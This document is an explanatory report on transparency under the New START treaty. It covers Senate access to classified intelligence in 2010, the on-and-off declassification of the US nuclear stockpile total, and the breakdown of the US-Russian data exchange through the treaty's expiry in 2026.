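On 29 June 2010, seven Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee complained that they still did not have the National Intelligence Estimate on New START, a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Committee received it the next day, according to its Democratic chair, Dianne Feinstein. In a speech that December, *New START Treaty*, Feinstein (2010) said her committee had sent the agencies more than 70 written questions about it and received detailed classified answers. In an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a former Intelligence Committee staff member recalls drafting a classified report for the committee on the treaty's verification.

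The Foreign Relations Committee held 12 hearings, two of them closed, one on the negotiations and one on monitoring. The Armed Services Committee held three closed briefings, on the intelligence estimate, on options for American forces and on the forces Russia might have under the treaty. Its chairman, Carl Levin, counted 20 hearings and four briefings across three committees, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

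Some senators had better access than others. Feinstein and the Republican Jon Kyl visited the negotiators in Geneva in November 2009 and wrote a classified memorandum about the trip. Kyl told the Senate that only members of its National Security Working Group, which followed arms control talks, and their designated staff could read the memorandum (Kyl 2009, *NSWG Travel*).

On 20 December 2010, two days before the final vote, the whole Senate met behind closed doors. The majority leader, Harry Reid, announced the session for 2 p.m. in the Old Senate Chamber, according to the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. The Washington Times (2010) called such sessions rare and reported that senators discussed secret assessments of the treaty's verification, and that the intelligence agencies had produced a new estimate that month. The Congressional Record also shows an opponent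 of the treaty complaining that day that the majority had already moved to end debate and was saying the treaty could not be amended.

### Force data and the negotiating record

Senators voted on New START in 2010 without seeing any declarations made under it, because the two governments first exchanged data under the treaty in March 2011. When the Senate considered START I, the MOU already contained figures for both sides. For New START, the Senate had only a list of categories that the parties would fill in later. It had to rely on American intelligence and on START I data that ended in July 2009 for information about current Russian forces.

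New START did not bar senators from seeing the data once they existed. Article VII omitted START I's express right to share data internally, but that right was unnecessary because the article restricted only release to the public. Each government could decide which of its own legislators and officials saw the other side's declarations.

The Republicans' main complaint about access concerned a different kind of secret, the negotiating record (the drafts, cables and notes that show what each side proposed and said). In their letter of 29 June, the seven senators asked for the full record, mainly because of missile defense. The treaty's preamble mentions a link between offensive and defensive weapons. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called this a statement of fact that did not limit American defenses, while Russian officials called it binding. Senators could not tell from the published text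 whether American negotiators had promised anything more.

The administration gave them accounts of the talks instead of the record. Officials held five closed briefings during the negotiations in 2009. The chief negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, testified in a closed hearing on 8 June 2010, and Clinton sent the classified summary in August. Five of the seven opposed the treaty, and in minority views printed with the committee's report, they found it "perplexing" that the administration would not share the record if it showed what officials said it did.

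The dissenters did not mention any reason the administration had given for withholding the record. One likely reason is that diplomats speak less freely if they expect legislators to read every draft and concession. If the record had leaked, as some of the Geneva cables later did, it would also have shown Russia which American positions were flexible.

The administration could also cite a principle the Senate had applied to treaties since 1988, that the United States must follow the meaning the president and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. That meaning comes from the treaty's text and what officials told the Senate, so a promise hidden in the negotiating record could not override Clinton's testimony. But the principle binds only the United States, and Russia could still argue that American negotiators had told it something else.

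The committee therefore proposed to state its reading of the treaty in the document that the United States would give Russia on ratification. Under that reading, the treaty's only limit on missile defenses was a ban on converting missile launchers into interceptor launchers, or the reverse. The dissenters wanted a similar statement about long-range missiles with conventional warheads, and said they wanted it because they could not see the record.

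### Opposite conclusions from the same intelligence

Feinstein and Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's Republican vice chairman, had access to the same estimate. Feinstein concluded that the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively. Bond had at first been inclined to support the treaty, but in his speech of 18 November, *New START Treaty* (Bond, 2010), he said that what he had learned from classified intelligence made that impossible. Each wrote a classified letter and urged colleagues to read it.

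The dispute was mostly about the limit of 1,550 warheads. The five dissenters on the Foreign Relations Committee preferred START I's method, which counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. They argued that ten inspections a year under New START would examine only two or three percent of Russia's missiles, and that inspecting one missile would not reveal how many warheads the others carried. They added that Russian covers had sometimes kept START I inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than allowed.

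The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* replies that the old method counted the wrong thing precisely. The United States had counted launchers because it could not count anything else, and the resulting warhead total was only indirectly related to the actual number.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's majority accepted part of the dissenters' case. It wrote that determining with certainty how many deployed warheads Russia had would still be difficult, as it had been under START I. It also saw a new problem, because Russia could now declare different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type. If Russia declared three on some and six on others, and inspectors found six on a missile declared with three, the mismatch could be a clerical error. That doubt had not arisen under START I, which counted a fixed number of warheads for each missile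 type.

But the majority cared more about whether Russia could cheat enough to matter without being detected. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates wrote to the committee that Russia could not, partly because American submarines at sea would survive an attack however many extra warheads Russia had. Russia could also expand its arsenal legally, since the treaty did not limit the bombs and cruise missiles available for its bombers.

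Both sides could have a point. Suppose Russia had 300 missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on each of 15 missiles, for 45 in all. If inspectors used all ten of a year's inspections at missile bases and checked one missile at random each time, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Over three years, the chance would rise to about 79 percent. The dissenters were right that inspections could not confirm the total precisely, but Russia would be taking a large risk of being caught to increase its warheads by three percent.

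### Why the public could not settle the dispute

The inspection rules were published, so the public could judge arguments about them. Senator Mark Kirk, for instance, objected that inspecting 800 Russian launchers at 18 inspections a year would take more than 40 years. Anyone who read the treaty could reply that the inspections were only meant as samples.

The public could not judge how well American satellites tracked mobile launchers, how confident the agencies were about each limit, or what had changed Bond's mind. Feinstein said the treaty would improve intelligence on Russia but that she was "unable to go into the specifics". Bond's evidence was in a letter that only senators could read.

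Outsiders could learn little about the intelligence senators received. On the day of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's vote in September 2010, Senator James Risch said he had received intelligence that should make his colleagues reconsider. According to The Washington Times (2010), the committee's chairman, John Kerry, took this seriously but asked him not to discuss it in open session. The committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4.

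James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, briefed senators on the new material two weeks later. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Approves New START* reports that Bob Corker, another Republican on the committee, said afterwards that Clapper had told him nothing new. The public knew that Risch thought the intelligence important and Corker did not, but could not tell who was right.

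Voters could look for other clues in senators' votes and officials' public statements. Corker and Johnny Isakson, who had signed the letter demanding more documents, both voted for the treaty in committee. Clapper said publicly that, from an intelligence perspective, the United States was better off with the treaty. His statement did not answer the dissenters, because the United States could learn more about Russia with the treaty than without it and still be unable to confirm the warhead limit.

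The government could probably have told the public more without exposing its methods. The Intelligence Committee's published comments on START I included a warning of "relatively low levels of monitoring confidence" about the cruise missiles carried by bombers. In the 2010 report, the section for that committee's views is a single paragraph that refers senators to the two classified letters. A short public statement identifying the limits that were hard to monitor would at least have shown voters where the agencies had doubts.

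### The conditions and the vote

The Senate also used its consent to secure information in the future. The committee's draft resolution of ratification contained ten conditions that would bind the president. Several required reports, certifications or consultations:

- Before the treaty entered into force, and every year afterwards, the president had to certify that the United States could monitor Russian compliance effectively and would have timely warning of any attempt to exceed the limits. From the second certification on, a report had to come with it, which could be classified.
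- By 31 January each year, starting in 2012, the president had to report on both sides' reductions and on how well the treaty's transparency measures were working. The report also had to certify that Russia was complying or explain in detail why it was not.
- If the president determined that Russia intended to break out of the limits, the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees had to hear immediately.
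- At least 15 days before the treaty commission considered certain new measures, the president had to consult the Foreign Relations Committee's two leaders on whether the change needed the Senate's consent.
- Before the treaty entered into force, the president had to certify that it did not oblige the United States to give Russia telemetry from missile defense interceptors.

A separate, nonbinding declaration asked for at least four briefings a year on compliance, covering disputes the United States planned to raise in the treaty commission and any raised there in the previous thirty days. Senators could therefore expect to follow disputes with Russia that the public might never hear about.

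The Senate amended the resolution on the floor before approving it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. Isakson said the amendments had settled concerns about missile defense and modernizing American nuclear weapons.

There is little public information about what Russian legislators saw before they approved the treaty. They evidently followed the American debate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, senior Russian officials criticized the Senate committee's handling of the treaty, and in November 2010 the chairman of the international affairs committee in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, said his committee would reopen its own work on the treaty.

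## The United States declassifies its total warhead stockpile

On 3 May 2010, ten days before President Obama sent New START to the Senate, the US government announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads on 30 September 2009. No treaty required it to publish this number, and the New START totals would not have revealed it. The government has since twice stopped and then resumed publishing stockpile figures.

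### What the stockpile figure counts

The U.S. government fact sheet released that day, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), divides the stockpile into active and inactive warheads. Active warheads are ready for use, could be ready at short notice, or serve as spares. They contain bottles of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and must be replaced as it decays. Inactive warheads are stored in depots without tritium. The stockpile total includes non-strategic weapons, which New START did not cover, such as the American bombs in Europe.

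The stockpile does not include retired warheads, which no longer work and are due to be dismantled by the Energy Department. In 2010 the government disclosed only that there were several thousand.

At the press briefing, a reporter asked whether New START would bring the 5,113 warheads down to 1,550. A defense official said it would not, because the stockpile would include spares, inactive warheads and shorter-range weapons as well as those 1,550 warheads (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, 2010).

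The stockpile figure also counts the bombers' actual weapons, while New START counts one warhead per bomber. Unlike the New START total, the stockpile figure excludes any conventional warheads on ballistic missiles. The United States had 1,419 warheads under New START's counting rules on 1 March 2023 and 3,748 in its stockpile that September.

In 2010, the officials would not say how many of the warheads were active, which types the stockpile contained or how many bombs were in Europe.

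### Releases and refusals

Until 2010, the government had published stockpile numbers only up to 1961. The new fact sheet added every year from 1962 to 2009, including the peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967. Later figures came out as follows:

| Stockpile at the end of September | Warheads | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | 3 May 2010 |
| 2013 | 4,804 | 29 April 2014 |
| 2014 | 4,717 | 2015 |
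| 2015 | 4,571 | 2016 |
| 2016 | 4,018 | 2017 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | March 2018 |
| 2018 | 3,785 | refused April 2019, published October 2021 |
| 2019 | 3,805 | withheld, published October 2021 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | refused late 2020, published October 2021 |
| 2021 | 3,713 | refused 2023, published July 2024 |
| 2022 | 3,768 | refused June 2023, published July 2024 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | refused February 2024, published July 2024 |

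The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) was the first fact sheet in four years and added figures for 2010 through 2013.

President Trump's administration published the 2017 figure but refused to publish the next one, the first interruption in disclosure. President Biden's administration resumed disclosure on 5 October 2021 with *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and dismantles warheads. In *NNSA Administrator Hruby's remarks to the United Nations First Committee Side Event* (2021), Hruby, the agency's head, presented the numbers to diplomats and called on Russia and China to do the same.

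The Biden administration then stopped disclosing the total too. Observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the 2021 figure at a conference in August 2022, but he gave only the percentage by which the stockpile had shrunk since 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests this was probably a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* gave the totals for all three missing years.

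That was still the latest official figure when *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated the stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. The paper says that publication depends largely on "the whims of the administration in power". The second Trump administration seems to have neither published a newer figure nor publicly refused to publish one.

### How the government decides

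The size of the stockpile falls under Formerly Restricted Data, a category of information that is still classified despite its name. This category covers the military use of warheads, including their explosive yields, numbers and storage sites, while "Restricted Data" mostly covers their design and the production of their nuclear material. According to Unredacted (2015), the Pentagon has had far more influence over Formerly Restricted Data than the Energy Department has, and has often resisted releases.

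Stockpile figures do not become public automatically after a set time, as many government secrets do. The Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to release them, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) explained in one of its declassification requests. If the two departments disagree about publishing data on the military use of nuclear weapons, the president decides, according to the Atomic Energy Act as published by the legal website Justia. Anyone may ask the Energy Department to declassify specific information.

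The 2010 decision did not commit the government to publish later figures, so each year's number needed a new decision. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy until 2021, repeatedly requested these releases. The Federation's *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* attributes the release of the 2017 figure to the Federation's own request.

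On 1 October 2018 Aftergood asked for the next stockpile total. The Energy Department replied on 5 April 2019 that the information "cannot be declassified at this time", as quoted in InDaily's *US nuclear warhead tally a state secret under Trump* (2019). The letter gave no reason. A working group of officials from the Energy and Defense Departments had made the decision. According to Aftergood's *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (2019), the Defense Department had objected to publication and the Energy Department had not. One department's objection was therefore enough to end nine years of openness.

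Aftergood also asked for the 2020 figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* reports that the working group denied the request without responding to his arguments. He asked again in March 2021 and had received no official answer when the government published the figure that October.

The 2024 release also followed a refusal. The government rejected the Federation's request in February but promised to tell it if the decision changed. The Federation wrote to President Biden in March, and the government released the numbers in July. The letter may have helped, but no official has publicly confirmed that it did.

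### How close outsiders had come

In February 2009 Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris estimated the stockpile at 5,200 warheads. *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Kristensen's first comment on the official figure, noted that they had been off by only 87 warheads, or less than 2 percent. Later articles by the Federation put the difference at 13, apparently because they used a different estimate.

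The error may have been smaller than 87 warheads, because the official figure describes September 2009, seven months after the estimate, and the stockpile was shrinking. It contained 5,273 warheads in September 2008 and 5,113 a year later. If it shrank steadily, it contained about 5,206 at the end of February 2009, almost exactly what Kristensen and Norris had estimated. They had some help from official announcements. The government said in 2004 that it would cut the 2001 stockpile nearly in half, and in December 2007 that it had done so and would cut another 15 percent.

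The later estimates were also close. The Federation's figures were 154 warheads too low for 2013, 50 too high for 2020 and 40 too low for 2023. Its estimate of retired warheads was much less accurate. In 2024 it estimated that 1,336 were awaiting dismantlement, while the government put the number at about 2,000. The Federation had expected the Energy Department to dismantle more warheads than it did. In 2023 the department dismantled only 69, the fewest in any year since 1994.

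Outsiders therefore learned little from the official figures about the size of the stockpile, but a good deal about how slowly the government was dismantling retired warheads.

### The arguments for and against publication

The officials who published the first figure hoped it would help American diplomacy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the United States to work toward disarmament, and the treaty's members were about to hold a review conference. The stockpile had shrunk by more than three-quarters since 1989, which was good evidence of progress. The officials also wanted other countries to follow the American example and the next treaty with Russia to cover stored and shorter-range warheads.

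The figures were useful to American diplomats, as became clear when they had no new ones to present. On 6 June 2023, Ambassador Bruce Turner addressed a session on nuclear transparency in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating forum. He had to use the 2020 figure because his government was still withholding the later ones. That same day, the government denied the Federation's request for the 2022 figure.

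The hope that other countries would follow has mostly failed. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that Britain and France followed the United States by giving more information about their arsenals after 2010. But Britain had already published a limit of fewer than 160 operational warheads in 2007, and France one of fewer than 300 warheads in 2008, so they may not have needed an American example. Russia and China have not published their totals, and New START expired without a successor to cover the warheads it had left out.

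An unnamed official who opposed publication told Aftergood in 2019 that the releases had not made Russia more open, and that the Pentagon now wanted more openness from China as well. Geller (2021), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, made a similar argument in *Why Did US Declassify Size of Its Nuclear Stockpile?*, written for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Geller doubted that an American example would persuade Russia or China to limit their forces.

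Opponents of disclosure were right that Russia and China would not reciprocate, but keeping the American total secret had not led either country to publish its own. Withholding a number gives a government leverage only if the other side badly wants it, and Moscow and Beijing could already read an estimate that was usually within a few percent of the American total.

The total also seems to offer rivals little military advantage. It doesn't reveal where the warheads are or how many are on missiles. At most, it helps a rival estimate how many extra warheads the United States could load in a crisis, and only roughly, because it includes shorter-range bombs and spares. In 2010 the intelligence agencies studied the question before the release, and the defense official reported very high confidence that publication posed no proliferation risk. Geller conceded that publishing the number "probably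 doesn't do much harm". The Washington Times (2021) reported that the Trump administration had kept it secret to protect deterrence, but the refusal letters did not include that argument.

A government might also worry about precedent, since one disclosure invites requests for another. On the day of the first release, Kristensen asked for separate totals for strategic and non-strategic warheads. The government resisted without much trouble, and the 2024 fact sheet still described non-strategic weapons only by their percentage decline since 1991. Secrecy can set a precedent too. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* argues that the American refusals helped Britain justify publishing less about its own forces.

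The argument from domestic accountability has held up best. The 2015 figures embarrassed Obama while he was still president. Kristensen used them to point out that Obama had cut the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* recounts. An outside estimate can't fully replace an official figure for this purpose. Aftergood notes that officials aren't allowed to discuss a classified number in public, so nobody can question them about it effectively, even if outsiders know roughly what it is.

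### Unilateral openness and treaty duties

The United States could publish the size of its stockpile without Russia's agreement, so it did not have to negotiate definitions or a release rule as the New START delegations did. Its own agencies still took time to agree. A commission led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger had recommended the release, and officials studied it throughout the 2010 review of nuclear policy but did not finish before the review was published. A defense official told a reporter that Russia had not received the figures in advance.

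The government could stop disclosing the stockpile just as easily, since it only had to turn down a request. Publishing the New START totals was also optional, but the treaty required the data exchange with Russia, so a new administration could not drop it simply because it preferred secrecy.

The interruptions hid two small increases in the stockpile. It grew by 20 warheads in the year to September 2019 and by 55 in the year to September 2022, the only years of growth between 1996 and 2023. The government was withholding the figures at the time, so the public learned of each increase about two years later. The Federation of American Scientists thought the first might reflect production of a new low-yield submarine warhead, or the return of some retired warheads to the stockpile. Its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* attributes the fluctuations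 of recent years to warheads moving in and out for maintenance and refurbishment. Nothing suggests that the government kept the figures secret to hide the increases, but secrecy made it harder to rule out a larger build-up.

No foreign inspector has the right to count the warheads in American depots, so readers can only check the published numbers against each other. The numbers for 2014 to 2020 are consistent. The United States had about 2,500 retired warheads in September 2014. Over the next six years, the stockpile fell by 967 warheads and the Energy Department dismantled 1,432. If every warhead that left the stockpile was retired, 2,500 + 967 − 1,432 = 2,035 retired warheads should have remained, and the government reported about 2,000.

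The next figures fit less well. Between September 2020 and September 2023 the department dismantled another 405 warheads, while the stockpile fell by only two. The same calculation gives about 1,600 retired warheads, but in July 2024 the government again reported about 2,000. Rounding may explain part of the gap. The military may also have retired several hundred warheads while rebuilt ones took their place in the stockpile, or retired more after September 2023. A member of the public can only file another declassification request, whereas under a treaty Russia could have asked about such a mismatch in the treaty commission and sent inspectors to the sites the treaty opened to them.

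## The exchange stops: 2023 to 2026

By the time Washington published those stockpile figures in July 2024, the treaty rights existed only on paper. Neither country had inspected the other's bases since early 2020, the treaty commission no longer met, and the two governments had stopped exchanging data.

### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. They kept exchanging data, and Russia delivered at least five more six-monthly declarations that American inspectors could not check.

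The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and on 8 August announced an inspection. Within a day, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, describes the dispute that followed. Russia relied on a clause in the Protocol that allows temporary exemptions, and complained that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites and that Russia had not identified any.

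The State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) adds that Russian inspectors had visas, usable routes for their aircraft, and the option of commercial flights. SIPRI notes that Russia also cited closed airspace, so its trouble with travel may have been real. That would have justified negotiating a flight route, but not closing every site at once.

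The treaty commission planned to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022, mainly to discuss inspections, but Russia called off the meeting days before. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the decision came from "the political level", and first described the meeting as postponed, then as cancelled, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty required the commission to meet within 45 days of the requested date. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance over both inspections and the meeting.

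President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (Bugos, 2023) reports that a law he signed on 28 February lets only the president decide whether to return. The same day, Russia formally informed the United States of the suspension and stopped sending treaty notifications.

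### What each side withheld

The next data exchange was due on 30 March 2023. After the United States confirmed that Russia would send nothing, it withheld its own data. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes three further steps that the United States took on 1 June.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | refused from August 2022 | refused from 1 June 2023 |
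| Commission meetings | refused from November 2022 | continued to offer them |
| Notifications under New START | stopped 28 February 2023 | stopped 1 June 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | stopped with the March 2023 set | stopped with the March 2023 set |
| Telemetry from missile tests | refused to agree on launches to cover | stopped 1 June 2023 |

To block inspections, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews, rejected pending applications and cancelled the standing clearance for their aircraft. It thought its decision on telemetry needed no special legal defense, because the treaty required an exchange only for launches both sides had agreed on.

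Two older agreements remained in effect. The United States still notified Russia of launches of land-based and submarine-launched missiles under a 1988 agreement, and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 one. Russia also promised to keep exchanging launch notices. These notices help prevent either side from mistaking a test or an exercise for an attack, which benefits both countries even when relations are bad. They reveal much less about the size of each side's forces than the New START database did.

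For three months in the spring of 2023, only the United States sent New START notifications. Russia still had the American database for September 2022 and received American notices of changes until the end of May, so it could work out most of the March 2023 file. The main gap was the warhead numbers, which the parties updated only in the six-monthly data sets. Russia therefore lost less information than it seemed to when Washington decided on 30 March to withhold that file, and lost more when Washington decided on 1 June to stop the notices.

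The countermeasures did not achieve their stated purpose of bringing Russia back into compliance. American openness may be part of the reason. Ending the exchange probably hurt the United States more than Russia, because Russia could learn a good deal about US forces from budgets, congressional hearings and more than a decade of published breakdowns, while the United States had few comparable sources on Russia.

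### The legal dispute

New START has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, as Bugos points out. However, the general law of treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty in some circumstances even if the treaty has no clause on suspension, and Russia invoked two of those circumstances.

Russia first accused the United States of a material breach, a violation serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. It said that Washington had exceeded the numerical limits, an accusation it had made for years about the converted submarine tubes and bombers, and that sanctions had impaired inspections. Second, it argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. The treaty's preamble refers to mutual security, and Russia claimed that the United States was now openly seeking its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

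The State Department rejected both arguments. It said the conversions left the tubes and bombers unable to use nuclear weapons, the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures for the tubes, and Russian inspectors were free to inspect them. It also argued that American support for Ukraine did not release Russia from a separate legal obligation. In a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023, it told Moscow that the suspension was invalid and that Russia was still bound by the treaty.

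The American position on the conversions was stronger, because Russia was refusing to use the procedures that could have tested its complaint. Russia's argument about Ukraine is harder to reject outright, but accepting it would make arms control treaties very fragile. Rivals sign such treaties because they expect to quarrel, and a serious quarrel would then be grounds for suspension.

The United States also had to justify its own withholding, and it called its four steps countermeasures rather than a suspension. Under international law, a countermeasure is a state's temporary failure to perform some of its own duties in response to another state's violation. It must be proportionate, reversible and aimed at bringing the other state back into compliance. Washington notified Russia of the steps in advance and offered to reverse them.

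By June 2023, both governments were withholding nearly the same things on different legal grounds. The difference affected whether they were legally bound to continue what they had not stopped doing. The United States held that the whole treaty remained in force, including its limits and its rules on secrecy. Russia had suspended the whole treaty, so its promise to respect the limits was a political choice. No court ruled on the question. The United States proposed an emergency session of the treaty commission in March 2023, but Russia refused to attend.

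### The totals of May 2023

On 15 May 2023, six weeks after withholding the database from Russia, the United States published its three totals for 1 March:

| 1 March 2023 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 662 | Not provided |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,419 | Not provided |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 800 | Not provided |

For twelve years, Russia had received far more information about American forces under the treaty than the American public had, but now both received the same three numbers. The State Department described them as a "small portion" of the data it had withheld, and the portion was very small if the full file ran to about 100 pages. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that Washington called the release voluntary.

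The release probably gave Russia something useful. Russia knew from the notifications how many American ICBMs and bombers were deployed on 1 March, so it could work out the number of warheads on submarines by the same subtraction that outside analysts used. This was the most important figure missing from its own reconstruction, although it still could not tell how those warheads were divided between the two submarine bases.

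The United States seems to have published no totals after these. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, says that the United States destroyed or used up six Minuteman IIIs and eight Trident II first stages that year, some of them in tests. It gives no American totals, and readers can't calculate new ones from these numbers, because the military can replace a missile with a spare. The government was still willing to disclose other figures, and in July 2024 it released three years of stockpile numbers. It may have seen no reason to keep issuing a table whose Russian column was always empty, but no official has publicly given that explanation.

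### What the United States could still tell about Russian forces

Each side could still use satellites to count most of what the treaty limited. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (late 2023) concluded that each side could probably monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but predicted that confidence about deployed warheads would decline over time.

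According to the State Department, the United States had lost Russia's declarations and notifications as well as the inspections. The declarations had given separate warhead totals for ICBMs and submarine missiles, along with figures for each base. The notifications had helped analysts follow changes between declarations. For example, if Russia reported that a submarine had unloaded its missiles before a long overhaul, American analysts knew that the warheads on them had left the deployed total.

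Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. As that declaration became more out of date, the department's public findings became less favorable to Russia.

| Year covered | Age of the last declaration at year's end | Finding on the warhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 months | Russia was likely under it at the end of the year |
| 2024 | 28 months | Russia was probably close to it for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times |

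For both years, the department said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year. In its report on 2022, it added that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For 2024, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It called the possible small excess a serious compliance concern, but did not find that it threatened American security. The details are in a classified annex.

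The department could reasonably be confident about a large excess and unsure about a small one. Loading hundreds of extra warheads would mean opening missiles at many silos and submarine piers, and satellites would probably detect some of that work. But a small excess could arise almost by accident. If one Russian submarine with 64 warheads had returned from overhaul before another went in, Russia's total would have risen from 1,549 to 1,613 until the second submarine unloaded its warheads.

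The department has not published its reasoning, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* states that the finding of a possible excess came from national technical means. Since satellites cannot see inside a missile, analysts presumably counted the loaded submarines and silos and assumed that each missile carried about as many warheads as before. This method works less well each year, as Russia replaces missiles and may change how many warheads they carry.

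Some critics thought the department was too trusting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) dismissed the finding for 2022 as "wishful thinking". It also quoted Paula DeSutter, a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, who considered New START's verifiability very low even with inspections. These criticisms are in tension, because if the inspections were as weak as DeSutter thought, the United States lost little when they stopped, and its assessments should have been about as reliable afterwards. Later reports support the first criticism to some extent, since by January 2025 the department no longer said that Russia was likely under the limit.

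The department conceded that full Russian cooperation would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads in 2024, but considered the missing information "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance. That seems right for a force so close to its limit. If Russia had declared 1,540 or 1,560 warheads, Washington would have known whether Russia claimed to be in compliance, and inspectors could have tested the claim.

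Russia did little to reduce the doubt. Its Foreign Ministry had said that the modernization of its forces was within the limits, according to a Russian press report reproduced in CISAC's *Conversation on high ceilings*. In December 2024 Russia again promised to respect the limits but would not discuss American concerns or provide information about them.

The public has since lost these assessments as well. The Senate had required the annual reports as a condition of approving New START, and that requirement ended with the treaty, according to *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, from the American nuclear security organization NTI. NTI wants Congress to restore such oversight through the annual defense bill.

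### The treaty expires

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for one year after it expired. The offer did not include verification or a new data exchange. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, Trump posted that the United States and Russia should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that a new agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones, and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks.

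In Abu Dhabi, American and Russian officials had meanwhile discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not. Asked on 17 February about such a deal, the American official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did, and that he expected the United States to stay within them for now. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2023 claim that the United States was already violating the limits. If Russia still counted the converted submarine tubes and bombers, the American total would be far above the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. Lavrov had evidently accepted the American count, or at least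 decided not to press the issue.

Those tubes may soon test his condition. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert the tubes back after 1 March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The last American declaration was exactly at the limit of 800, so reopening the four disabled tubes on a single submarine would put the United States over it unless the military removed launchers elsewhere. Russia can learn about the plan without a data exchange because the funding is in a public law.

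Extra warheads would be harder to track. The Federation estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. It estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Either government could deploy some of these warheads without building new silos or submarines. Inspections used to check for such changes directly, and without them each side has a reason to plan for the worst.

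The two countries could resume an exchange without a new treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists data exchanges among the measures some experts propose for a period without arms control, and notes that a president may make nonbinding commitments without a Senate vote. The Federation suggests that countries could help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers instead of admitting foreign inspectors. Neither idea has led to an agreement. The satellite plan would also leave the warhead problem largely unsolved.

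Months later, the two countries still had no regular dialogue. In June 2026 Ryabkov acknowledged some American signals about possible talks, but said that Washington first had to change its policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). In August an unnamed source told a Russian newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

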